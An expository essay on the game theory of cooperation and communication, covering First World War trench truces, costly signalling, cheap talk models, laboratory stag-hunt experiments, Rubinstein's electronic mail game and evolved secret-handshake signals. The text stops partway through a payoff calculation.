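Axelrod's main historical example comes from the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and memoirs to study how soldiers on the Western Front avoided killing each other between the large battles of the First World War. The same battalions often faced each other across a few hundred yards for long periods. Axelrod argues that they were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the enemy did, harming them would help a unit if a major battle came, but both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual shooting.

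At first the opposing soldiers often talked to each other. They fraternised at Christmas 1914, and in the following months they sometimes arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one sector they reserved the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business" and used a flag to mark places that snipers would not fire on. The high commands then court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare.

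The men went on restraining themselves without spoken agreements. Some stopped firing in heavy rain and did not start again when the weather cleared. A soldier in 1915 remarked that his side could easily shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts, but that the Germans would then stop his own rations. The commanders had in effect tested whether the truces needed speech, but the test was imperfect because in some sectors the two sides had already come to know each other by talking.

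Speech also remained important within each army. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing men told their replacements what the enemy would tolerate. One British officer learned from the French unit he relieved that it never fired first but returned two shots for every one. Without such explanations, each new battalion might have had to discover the terms under fire.

Much of the shooting that continued was ritual. A British colonel worked out the German gunners' targets and timing so exactly that he could walk towards a place under fire, knowing the shells would stop before he got there. A British gun fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot, and some German soldiers crawled out to watch the shell burst. Axelrod calls such fire a "double message", which looked like aggression to headquarters but meant peace to the enemy. Yvonne Chiu adds, in the Institute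 for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, that gunners who repeatedly "just missed" were also showing that they could do harm if the truce broke down.

The ritual firing was therefore a signal, much like the lanterns in Lewis's example. Through repetition, the soldiers had built up a code in which a shell at the usual time and place meant that nothing had changed. Unlike the lanterns, the shells were also partial evidence of what they signaled, because a gun firing at an empty field is not killing anyone at that moment. They were weaker evidence about the next day, since a unit planning an attack could keep up the routine until the attack began. Like Herodotus's merchants, the soldiers cooperated without a shared spoken language, but they still needed signals.

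The truces broke down when headquarters began to order raids, in which 10 to 200 men entered the enemy trenches to kill or capture soldiers. Soldiers could not fake a raid, because commanders expected to see prisoners or casualties. In a passage quoted in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015), Ashworth says raiding made "problematic the communication of peace motives". Raids also forced the men to do real harm, so we cannot use this history to separate the effect of losing the signal from the effect of losing restraint.

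Northcott and Alexandrova doubt that Axelrod's game explains the truces. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the game does not explain why they arose in some sectors but not in most. Axelrod's analysis also does not predict that breaches would be common or that soldiers would usually retaliate three times over. Ashworth's own explanation, that truces occurred mostly between non-elite units, does not rely on game theory. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, denies that the soldiers were generally in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that holding fire reduced their own risk immediately.

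If Gelman is right, many truces were easier to keep than Axelrod supposed, which makes them weaker evidence that repetition can overcome a real temptation. But the soldier who thought about the ration wagons did expect retaliation, so fear of it mattered in at least some places. The truces are still a well-documented case of enemies limiting the harm they did each other after their commanders had largely stopped them from talking.

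### What repetition leaves open

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but also many other arrangements. It is an equilibrium for both players always to defect, however much they value the future. An equilibrium can also be unequal. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once. The first averages 2.25 points a round and the second 3.5, both more than the 1 point each would get if cooperation collapsed. If *w* is close enough to 1, the threat of permanent retaliation can therefore sustain this arrangement, just as it sustains equal cooperation.

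The payoffs do not determine which arrangement the players will adopt, and some arrangements are harder to reach without talking. A player can show by its first move that it is willing to cooperate every time, but it can hardly show by its moves alone that it intends to defect every fourth round and regards this as fair, because its first defection will look like a betrayal. Players who can talk can propose such terms in advance, though they may disagree about them.

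Errors also make cooperation harder to sustain. With grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Two players using tit for tat do better, but if one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 points each per round. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. Over a very long game, the players spend a quarter of their rounds cooperating, half taking turns exploiting each other, and a quarter both defecting. They average 2.25 points per round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. This holds however rare the mistakes are, as long as they happen occasionally.

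Forgiving rules reduce the damage. Borufsen's program had ways to escape both mutual and alternating defection. In the trenches, retaliation tended to die down because many shots missed. Words can help too. Axelrod retells a British officer's story of a salvo that landed while soldiers from both sides were standing in the open. It hurt nobody, but the British began to swear at the Germans. A Saxon soldier then climbed up and shouted that his side was very sorry and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. No single shot or pause could have conveyed that. But a soldier who had meant the attack could have shouted the same thing just as easily. The British had better reason to believe the Saxon if his unit had kept the peace before and if the shelling stopped.

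### Paying to be believed

Agents who meet only once have no record to point to and no future dealings to lose, but they may still be able to prove something about themselves through a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence explained how in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education adds nothing to a worker's value, but an amount *y* of it costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker only *y*/2, because the more able worker finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education raises either kind of worker's pay by 1. If the required amount is between 1 and 2, it costs the less able worker more than 1 and the more able worker less than 1. Only the more able workers therefore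 study, so employers are right to believe that workers with the required education are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals in 1975. He argued that peahens can trust a peacock's tail as a sign of quality because it is a burden that only a high-quality male can carry and survive. Many biologists doubted this could work until Alan Grafen modeled it mathematically in 1990. In Grafen's model, male quality is a number between 0.2 and 0.8, and each unit of display multiplies a male's payoff by that number. One unit of display therefore leaves a male of quality 0.8 with four fifths of his payoff and a male of quality 0.2 with one fifth. Because better males lose less by displaying, they can display more, and females can infer quality from the display.

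The stag hunt shows how this could work between possible partners. Suppose a hunter meets a stranger who may be either trustworthy or an exploiter, someone who always does best by hunting hare. If the hunter trusts the stranger, the hunter will hunt stag. The stranger's payoffs are then as follows.

| Stranger | If trusted | If not trusted | Value of being trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 9 | 7 | 2 |
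| **Exploiter** | 8 | 7 | 1 |

A free promise to hunt stag does not distinguish trustworthy strangers from exploiters, because both gain by being believed. Suppose the stranger can first give up 1.5, for example by giving away part of the day's food. A trustworthy stranger who does this and is believed ends up with 7.5, which is better than 7, while an exploiter would end up with 6.5, which is worse. Only a trustworthy stranger will do it, so the hunter can safely go after the stag. Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 has this effect, because exploiters would also make a smaller one and nobody would make a larger one.

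Spence's workers differ in how much the signal costs them, whereas the strangers face the same cost but differ in how much they gain from being trusted. Either difference can make a signal credible. Both examples also involve waste. The trustworthy stranger gives up 1.5 points that it could have kept if the hunter had been at least seven-eighths sure from the start that it was trustworthy.

If the hunters are strangers, the right cost for the gesture depends on how common exploiters are. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunter is trustworthy, and suppose each hunts stag only if both have made the gesture. The gesture then brings a trustworthy hunter an expected gain of 2*p* and an exploiter a gain of *p*, so its cost has to lie between *p* and 2*p*. When half of all hunters are exploiters, that is between 0.5 and 1. A gesture costing 1.5 would be too costly even for trustworthy hunters,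 because half the time they would make it and have nobody to hunt with.

Costly signals need less shared language than promises do, because their credibility comes from their cost. But the observer must know what the cost is and realise that the act is meant as a signal. A stranger who burns a heap of grain will not convince an observer who thinks the grain was mouldy. If the hunter treated every gift of food as foolishness, strangers would have no reason to give any, and the hunters would be in another kind of babbling equilibrium.

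### Reassurance and alliances

States also have to judge whether other states are trustworthy, and no government above them enforces their agreements. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied costly signalling to this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his models, some states want only security and would cooperate if they trusted the other side, while others would exploit any state that cooperated. A reassuring gesture has to give up enough that an expansionist state would refuse to make it, but not so much that a state seeking security would be afraid to. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million men. On Kydd's account, concessions of this kind persuaded Western governments that Soviet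 intentions were peaceful, which Soviet declarations had failed to do.

States use signals to threaten enemies as well as to reassure them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat or promise credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by committing publicly, so that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them if they back down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that writers on international relations had often confused the two.

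The difference matters a great deal to an honest party, as the stag hunt shows. Suppose that instead of giving away 1.5 points, the stranger publicly promises to hunt stag and will lose 1.5 points if it hunts hare. An exploiter who breaks the promise gets 6.5, no better than before. A trustworthy stranger keeps the promise, loses nothing and gets the full 9. Tied hands therefore deter the exploiter without waste, but somebody has to impose the penalty. Fearon's leaders can tie their hands because they answer to a public at home, even though they deal with other states in something like a state of nature. They also have to use words, or something equally explicit, so that the public knows what they promised.

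In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this increases the risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation combines the two kinds. It costs money whatever happens, and it makes a state more willing to fight by improving its chances in a war. Bluffing is possible in his model, so an observer cannot treat an expensive military move as proof of resolve.

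In *Alliances: Why Write Them Down?* (2000), James Morrow asked why states sign mutual defence treaties when no court can make them fight. States with an obvious interest in defending each other will do so without a treaty, and without such an interest a treaty may not be enough. Part of his answer is that states' common interests are often not obvious, and a formal alliance can reveal them to friends and enemies. A public treaty also makes it harder for a government to back out, since breaking it would damage the government's reputation abroad and its standing at home.

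As Morrow had pointed out in the 1990s, a serious alliance also has costs in peacetime. Allies plan and train together, coordinate their foreign policies and give up some freedom to act alone. A state that did not expect to honour the alliance would have less reason to accept these burdens. They also make the allies better at fighting together, so they are not pure waste, as education is in Spence's model.

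Allies still need words to specify what they have promised, as Hobbes's argument about conditional agreements would suggest. A costly signal such as a joint exercise may show that a state is serious about defending its partner, which helps make its promise credible, but it cannot show whether the promise covers an attack on a distant colony or a war that the partner started.

### Honest signals that cost almost nothing

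In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that animals with conflicting interests can signal honestly at no cost, provided false signals are costly enough. For a time, many biologists had taken Zahavi's idea to mean that honest signals between such animals must be costly. In the paper's simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true quality at no cost, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then does best by signalling its true quality, and none bears any cost. They also proved that the penalty need not be so extreme. Honest signals can cost almost nothing even when the cost varies smoothly with the claim, provided it rises steeply enough just above the truth. The same principle applies to the stranger who kept a public promise in the stag hunt and incurred no penalty.

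Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they can fight, and a bib takes few resources to grow. Other sparrows can test this signal by coming closer or, at worst, starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality until long after she has chosen him, so she has to rely on a costly signal. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals will use signals that take few resources to produce where their interests coincide or the receiver can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

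Human speech is more like the sparrow's bib, since lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. Lachmann and colleagues argue that language could hardly work in any other way. They imagine a man asking a relative for food with six words, "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". The word "two" would have to be costly enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needed one, but that cost would also stop him from ever asking for two apples. No set of costs on the separate words would keep all nine possible requests both honest and usable. Listeners can solve the problem by punishing false claims as whole sentences. Because the penalty then does not depend on how the words sound, the words can be arbitrary, as in Lewis's signalling systems.

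People do not punish every falsehood. If a car dealer claims that a car does 30 miles to the gallon when it does 20, the buyer may sue him or warn others about him. If he claims that it does 10, the buyer will probably not mind. Dealing with someone repeatedly can let people penalize him for lying, as it did with Hume's promise-breaker. Language helps because people can tell each other who has lied, so even people the liar has never met can penalize him.

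Socially imposed penalties make misunderstandings harmful. Sparrows that often misread each other's bibs would fight even if every bib were honest, and a person can likewise suffer for a lie they never told. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect punishment to favour precise and redundant ways of speaking. However, they call their account of language a sketch. A complete one would have to explain why anyone punishes liars, since the person who does so bears the burden while others share the benefit.

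On their account, people still need costly signals when they will meet only once, when nobody can verify a claim, or when the gain from a lie would exceed the expected punishment. A promise of mutual defence can meet the last two conditions. Nobody can test it until an attack comes, and an ally that stays out of a war may avoid losses in lives and money far greater than the harm to its reputation. Allies therefore have reason to want bases and joint exercises as well as a treaty. By contrast, two neighbours who trade grain every week can usually rely on each other's word, because they can inspect the grain and stop dealing with a cheat.

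## Cheap talk theory since 1982

A seller who lies about the weight of a sack of grain may lose a customer, but some statements matter only once, and the listener cannot check them in time. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a speaker can convey through such statements when the speaker and listener want similar but not identical things. Later theorists asked the same question about statements of intent, and about speakers and listeners who only partly share a language.

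### How much a biased sender can convey

The model has a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who does not know it but chooses an action that affects them both. Imagine that a village sees raiders coming and asks an ally with 100 fighters for help. Let *t*, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of its fighters that the ally would send if it knew the size of the raid, and suppose every value of *t* is equally likely. The village would prefer *t* + *b*. It wants slightly more help than the ally does because it has more to lose, but it does not want every fighter, since it has to feed them. Both sides know *b*, the sender's bias. If the ally sends a share *a*, each side loses the square of the distance between *a* and the share it wanted:

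- ally: (*a* − *t*)²
- village: (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The village cannot credibly report an exact number. If the ally believed the number, the village would add *b* to it. If the ally subtracted *b* to allow for this, the village would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise messages. If the ally can draw only a few different conclusions from the village's messages, even the smallest possible exaggeration may be bigger than the village wants.

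Sobel and Crawford showed that communication in equilibrium always takes this form. The sender divides the range of *t* into intervals and in effect reports only which interval *t* lies in. To find the intervals, take three neighbouring cut points *x*, *y* and *z*. If the ally learns that *t* is between *x* and *y*, it does best to send the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. If it learns that *t* is between *y* and *z*, it sends (*y* + *z*)/2. A village whose *t* is exactly *y* must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise villages just to one side of *y* would switch. The share it wants, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

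*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4

Rearranging gives *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, the village can send *N* distinguishable messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

Suppose the village wants five more fighters than the ally would choose to send, so *b* is 0.05. The expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three messages. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the cut points are about 0.133 and 0.467. The equilibrium in numbers of fighters is as follows.

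| Message | Fighters the ally would send if fully informed | Fighters it sends |
|---|---|---|
| "Small raid" | 0 to 13 | 7 |
| "Medium raid" | 13 to 47 | 30 |
| "Large raid" | 47 to 100 | 73 |

A village wants 15 fighters but needs only 10 in its ally's judgment. It tells the truth and gets 7, because calling the raid medium would bring 30, which is further from 15. The messages become vaguer towards the top of the range, the direction in which the village is tempted to exaggerate.

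Even two messages require 4*b* to be less than 1, so at a bias of 0.25 or more the village can convey nothing, no matter how many words the two sides share.

Even three crude messages greatly reduce both sides' losses. The ally's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, if it hears nothing, and about 0.016 if it hears one of the three messages. The village's average loss is higher than the ally's by *b*², or 0.0025, in both cases, so before the raid both sides prefer the equilibrium with three messages. The village would do much better still if it could commit to reporting the exact number, because its loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025. Its temptation to exaggerate therefore hurts the village itself, even though the ally correctly allows for the exaggeration.

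### Farrell, Aumann and the stag hunt

Nothing the village said could change the size of the raid. But a speaker who states an intention still controls the action, and being believed may change what the speaker wants to do. Joseph Farrell argued in the 1980s that a listener should therefore believe any self-committing statement, meaning one the speaker would want to carry out if believed, such as "I will hunt stag" in the stag hunt described earlier. Robert Aumann objected that the statement must also be self-signalling, meaning that a speaker who did not intend to carry it out would prefer not to be believed. "I will hunt stag" does not meet this second condition.

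To see what divides them, let *q* be the probability that the listener will hunt stag on hearing "stag", and suppose the listener otherwise hunts hares. The speaker's expected payoffs after saying "stag" are:

- hunting stag: 9*q*
- hunting hares: 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) = 7 + *q*

A speaker who says "hare" gets only 7 if the listener then hunts hares, so he says "stag" whatever he means to do. He keeps his word if *q*, the probability that the listener believes him, is at least 7/8. Without a message, each hunter had to be just as sure that the other would hunt stag. If *q* is one half, the speaker expects 7.5 from breaking his word and 4.5 from keeping it. Listeners are right to believe a speaker who expects to be believed, because he keeps his word, and right to doubt one who expects doubt, because he bluffs. Charness remarks that both views are internally consistent.

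Farrell thought the order of events might matter. He wrote in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a speaker has already decided what to hunt before he speaks, but that matters are less clear if he speaks first and decides afterwards.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, made Aumann's objection precise by giving the speaker private information. In their main example, two firms decide at the same time whether to invest in a new technology. Investing returns 100 to a firm if the other also invests, and nothing otherwise. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows its actual cost. Each firm also receives a spillover *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

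The first firm never invests when its cost is 110, so the second firm can expect to gain at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 by investing. If the firms cannot talk, neither invests, even when both have low costs and would profit from investing together.

Suppose the first firm can announce its cost. If *x* is −1, perhaps because one firm's upgrade inconveniences the other, a high-cost firm does not want the second firm to invest, so it has no reason to lie. In equilibrium the first firm tells the truth, and both invest whenever its cost is low. If *x* is 1, a high-cost firm claims to have low costs in order to collect the spillover. The second firm therefore learns nothing from the claim, and neither invests. Raising *x* from −1 to 1 makes joint investment more rewarding for both firms but prevents them from arranging it.

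The high-cost firm corresponds to Aumann's hare hunter. Baliga and Morris prove that cheap talk conveys nothing if the listener has only two actions and every kind of speaker prefers the same one. When the listener has more than two actions, they find exceptions, but these are fragile. Their result also explains why talk worked in the village hunt described earlier, where villagers had private costs of hunting. A villager whose cost was too high gained nothing from the others' going out, so he could honestly say "no". If their absence had left more hares for him, he would have said "yes" to get them to go, and honesty would no longer have been an equilibrium.

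### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Three groups ran experiments on the dispute, using payoffs that differed in whether a player who meant to play safe could gain by convincing the other player to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues (1992) used a game in which the safe action paid 800 whatever the other player did, and successful cooperation paid each player 1,000. Announcing the cooperative action was therefore self-committing, and a player who meant to play safe had no reason to bluff, since they would earn 800 whether or not they were believed.

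Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, repeated that game and added one in which the safe action paid 700 if the other player also chose it and 900 if the other player chose the cooperative action. A speaker could therefore gain 200 from a false announcement, compared with 10 in Charness's stag hunt. The table gives the rates as Charness reports them, using "stag" for the cooperative action in each game.

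| Experiment | Gain from a false announcement | Who sent messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | None | One player | 0% of pairs both chose stag | 53% of pairs |
| Cooper and colleagues | None | Both players | 0% of pairs both chose stag | 90% of pairs |
| Clark and colleagues | 200 | Both players | 19% of choices were stag | 42% of choices |
| Charness | 10 | One player | 17% of pairs both chose stag | 86% of pairs |

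Clark and colleagues' results favour Aumann. Players announced stag 81 per cent of the time but chose it about half as often. Even when both players had announced stag, only 50 per cent of their choices were stag. In the repeat of Cooper's game, where nobody could gain by bluffing, the figure was 96 per cent.

Charness's results support Farrell. Senders announced stag 95 per cent of the time, and after that announcement players in both roles chose stag 94 per cent of the time. Charness also varied the payoff for hunting stag alone, so that a hunter needed to be two-thirds, five-sixths or seven-eighths sure that the partner would do the same. With messages, both players chose stag in 84, 88 and 86 per cent of pairings respectively. The greater risk in Clark and colleagues' game is therefore unlikely to explain why talk had so little effect there. The size of the temptation to bluff is a better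 candidate, since a successful bluff was worth a fifth of the cooperative payoff in their game but only a ninth in Charness's. But the experiments also differed in who could speak, so this explanation remains a guess.

Charness considered whether his senders kept their word simply because they had put it in writing. In his prisoner's dilemma, described earlier, most senders promised in writing to cooperate and then defected, which suggests that writing was not the reason.

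He also tested Farrell's point about timing by making some senders record their action before they wrote their message. Cooperation then fell to a level not very different from that of players who could not communicate, and whether the remaining difference was statistically significant depended on the test. Standard theory does not predict this drop, because the receiver sees only the message in either case and the sender learns nothing between the two steps. Perhaps senders who have already chosen hare notice more readily that they could gain by lying, and receivers expect them to.

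In Cooper's game, the players did better when both could speak, probably because each needed reassurance. But when players want to coordinate and disagree about how, a second speaker can make coordination harder. In the game economists call the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a club. If both announce their favourite, they are no closer to meeting. Farrell and Rabin compare them to pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other, and cite an experiment with a similar game in which one-way messages worked much better than two-way messages. They also report Rabin's theorem that if the players can talk for long enough, each can expect to do at least as well, in any plausible equilibrium, as in the equilibrium the other likes best, since a player can always give up and let the other choose.

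### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Talking does not help two purely selfish players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. As calculated earlier, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A message can change what a player expects the other to do, but not which action is better for that player, so both defect no matter what they say.

A costly signal of the kind discussed earlier does not help either, because it works by revealing which players are trustworthy, and no purely selfish player in this game is trustworthy.

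Farrell and Rabin ask why, if talk is useless, stories of the prisoner's dilemma usually put the prisoners in separate cells. One reason they give is that real prisoners might change the game. If one can credibly threaten to kill the other for confessing, confessing no longer has its original payoff. The threat is made in words, but it works because the speaker can carry it out later.

### What a shared language adds

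In the models so far, any word can mean anything or, in a babbling equilibrium, nothing. Streb and Torrens (2011), in *Meaningful Talk*, argue that this leaves out what speakers of the same language know. In their account, the listener first decodes the message and then decides whether to believe its literal meaning or disregard it.

They illustrate the difference with the sale of a used car. The buyer and seller have to find each other before they can trade, and if the seller says "meet me on the left", the buyer can believe it because both want to meet. If the seller then says that the car is in great shape, the buyer understands this equally well but learns nothing about its condition, because the owner of a bad car would say the same.

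Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, worked out what a shared language can guarantee when people announce their intentions. Suppose that in the battle of the sexes only the person who prefers the opera can speak, and can say "opera" or "club". The listener has four possible strategies: always go to the opera, always go to the club, follow the message, or do the opposite of what it says. Lo represents a shared language by removing the last strategy, so if the message affects what the listener does, the listener follows its literal meaning.

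Lo then repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The argument has three steps.

1. A speaker who is going to the opera wants the listener there too, so saying "club" can only hurt. In the same way, a speaker who is going to the club does not say "opera".
2. The listener now knows that the message is true, so following it is better than ignoring it.
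3. The speaker, who knows that the listener will follow, says "opera" and goes there.

Babbling has disappeared, and the players are certain to coordinate. In the stag hunt, the same procedure stops after the first step. A speaker says "stag" whether she means to hunt stag or hares, because either way she wants the listener to hunt stag. The listener therefore cannot tell what the speaker will do, and every outcome possible without talk remains possible. Lo's result supports Aumann. A shared language guarantees coordination when the statement is both self-committing and self-signalling, but not in the stag hunt.

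A more expressive language can also lead people to share less information. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, an employee, Sally, knows which of two tasks needs doing. The firm can hire her for one of the tasks or as a manager who will choose between them. She gets 2 if it hires her for the right task, 1 for the wrong task and 3 as manager. The firm gets 5, −2 and 3 respectively. If she can only name a task, there is an equilibrium in which she names the right one and the firm hires her to do it. If she can also say "I won't tell you" and be understood, the firm's best response to that message is to make her manager, because guessing the task would bring it only 1.5 on average. She therefore doesn't name the task, and the firm gets 3 instead of 5.

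Words can also lose their literal meanings as speaker and listener reason about each other's motives. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, models this reasoning as starting from the words' ordinary meanings. The payoffs in one of his examples fit a job applicant who is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and who may ask a firm for independent work, supervised work or no job.

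| Applicant | Independent work | No job | Supervised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Unskilled** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 2 |

The first number in each cell is the applicant's payoff and the second is the firm's. If the firm grants every request, a skilled applicant asks for independent work and an unskilled one asks for supervised work. But then the firm realises that anyone asking for supervision is unskilled, and rejects them. The unskilled applicant therefore asks for independent work as well, since even failing at it is better than being rejected. Both kinds of applicant now make the same request, so although the firm understands the words, it can't tell from them who is skilled, and it supervises everyone.

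### Messages that may not arrive

Even a truthful message in a shared language may get lost. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show how much trouble a small chance of loss can cause. His argument also works with the payoffs of the stag hunt.

Suppose there is a stag in the forest on half of all days and only Ann can see whether there is one. Hunting a stag that is not there brings 0. When Ann sees a stag, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

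If Bob has received nothing, there is almost certainly no stag, so he hunts hares. Suppose Ann has seen a stag and her computer has sent one message but received no reply. Either her message got lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Bob is hunting hares. Ann therefore thinks the chance that he will hunt stag is less than one half. She would need it to be at least seven-eighths to hunt stag herself, so she hunts hares too.

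Next suppose Bob has received one message and his computer has replied, but he has heard nothing more. His reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ann's next message. If his reply was lost, Ann is in the position just described and is hunting hares, so Bob hunts hares as well. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. In the only equilibrium, neither ever hunts stag, even when both know there is one and each knows that the other knows. A more reliable channel does not help unless it is perfect.

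Cooperation fails partly because the confirmations never end, so there is always another message to wait for, and its absence always gives a reason to doubt. If Ann's computer sent a single message and Bob's never replied, she could be 99 per cent sure that he had received it. In one equilibrium, she would hunt stag whenever she saw one, he would hunt stag whenever he received the message, and they would succeed on 99 per cent of the days with a stag. If Bob's computer sent one confirmation and the exchange then stopped, they could still succeed on about 98 per cent of those days.

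Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player whose screen showed 17 messages would refuse to cooperate. The argument for refusing is a long chain of reasoning that people probably don't follow very far, but a program that computed the equilibrium exactly would refuse.

### Words that may not be understood

Agents can also be uncertain about each other's vocabulary. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, studied speakers who may lack some words and listeners who are unsure which words a speaker has. In their example, a customer wants a bow saw but may not know what it is called. If she asks for a hacksaw, the sales clerk cannot tell whether she really wants a hacksaw or is using the nearest word she knows. She may not know whether he knows which words she knows.

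Blume and Board prove that when the speaker and listener want the same thing, and the listener is nearly always right about which words the speaker has, any remaining doubts about what each knows of the other's knowledge cause only a negligible loss on average. The customer and clerk may sometimes misunderstand each other, but they do almost as well as they would with a fully shared vocabulary.

When their interests partly conflict, the same doubts can destroy communication. Blume and Board give an example whose payoffs fit another hunt. On good days, each hunter gets 3 if both go out and 1 if both stay at home. If only one goes out, that hunter loses 10 and the other gets 2. On bad days, anyone who goes out loses 10. Good and bad days are equally likely, and only the speaker knows which it is. If it is common knowledge that she has the words "go" and "stay", there is an equilibrium in which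 she says "go" on good days and both go out.

Suppose instead that there is some chance that the speaker knows only one of the words. If the listener thinks this is likely, he stays at home, because "go" may be the only word she can say. A speaker who knows both words but thinks the listener probably doubts it also stays at home. On good days she still says "go", since she gets 2 instead of 1 if he goes out. So a listener who knows that she has both words, but suspects that she is unaware he knows this, has no reason to believe her either. The same reasoning applies at every further level, as in the electronic mail game, and both hunters always stay at home.

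This result depends on the speaker's small gain from a false "go". With payoffs that give a hunter who stays at home nothing when the other goes out, Blume and Board find an equilibrium in which the hunters can communicate again once they know enough about each other's vocabulary. Lewis had required common knowledge for a language to be a convention. On this analysis, agents with the same goal can communicate with less, but agents who are tempted to mislead each other may need it.

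Blume concludes in *Meaning in Communication Games* that agents who share no language at all cannot communicate effectively, even if their interests are identical. His model covers a single occasion and holds the language fixed, so it does not show what the agents could achieve by learning from repeated attempts.

Between these extremes, agents can even benefit from understanding each other less well. Blume gives an example in *Correlation through Language Games* based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 4. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets 0. Drivers who understand each other perfectly can use their messages like a coin toss to decide who swerves, and each then averages 3.5. They cannot agree that both will swerve, because a driver who was sure the other would swerve would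 go straight.

Now suppose that each driver understands the other's message with probability 2/3, and that a driver who does not understand swerves to be safe. The driver assigned to swerve therefore always does. The other goes straight on two-thirds of the time and otherwise swerves, in which case both get 4. They never crash, and each now averages 11/3, or about 3.67. If the probability of understanding fell below 2/3, a driver who did not understand would think the other so likely to swerve that going straight on would be the better choice, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

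## Evolution and learning of signals since 1990

Cheap talk theory assumes that speakers and listeners understand the game and reason about each other's motives. Bacteria exchange signals without doing either. Starting in 1990, theorists studied how a signal with no meaning could affect a population whose members follow fixed rules. In such a population, the more successful rules spread because their users have more offspring or more imitators.

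### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, Robson (1990) imagined a population stuck in a poor equilibrium and a mutant that sends a signal nobody else sends. The mutant acts like everyone else toward partners who don't send the signal, but tries for the better outcome with those who do. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake.

When a share *h* of the players in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier are mutants and the rest always defect, a silent defector gets 1 from every partner, because the mutants defect against it. A mutant gets 3 from other mutants and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 3*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 2*h*. The mutants therefore do better however rare they are. Unlike Axelrod's newcomers, a lone handshaker loses nothing before a second one appears.

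But sooner or later another mutation produces impostors, who send the signal and defect against everybody. If their share is *i*, the average payoffs are:

- handshaker: 3*h* + 0*i* + (1 − *h* − *i*) = 1 + 2*h* − *i*
- impostor: 5*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 4*h*

Impostors always do better than handshakers, so they spread until nobody cooperates and the signal means nothing. Robson found that a population playing the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome only temporarily.

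In the stag hunt the same mutant can last. Suppose everyone hunts hares, and handshakers hunt stag only with partners who send the signal. The payoffs are now:

- handshaker: 9*h* + 0*i* + 7(1 − *h* − *i*) = 7 + 2*h* − 7*i*
- impostor: 8*h* + 7(1 − *h*) = 7 + *h*

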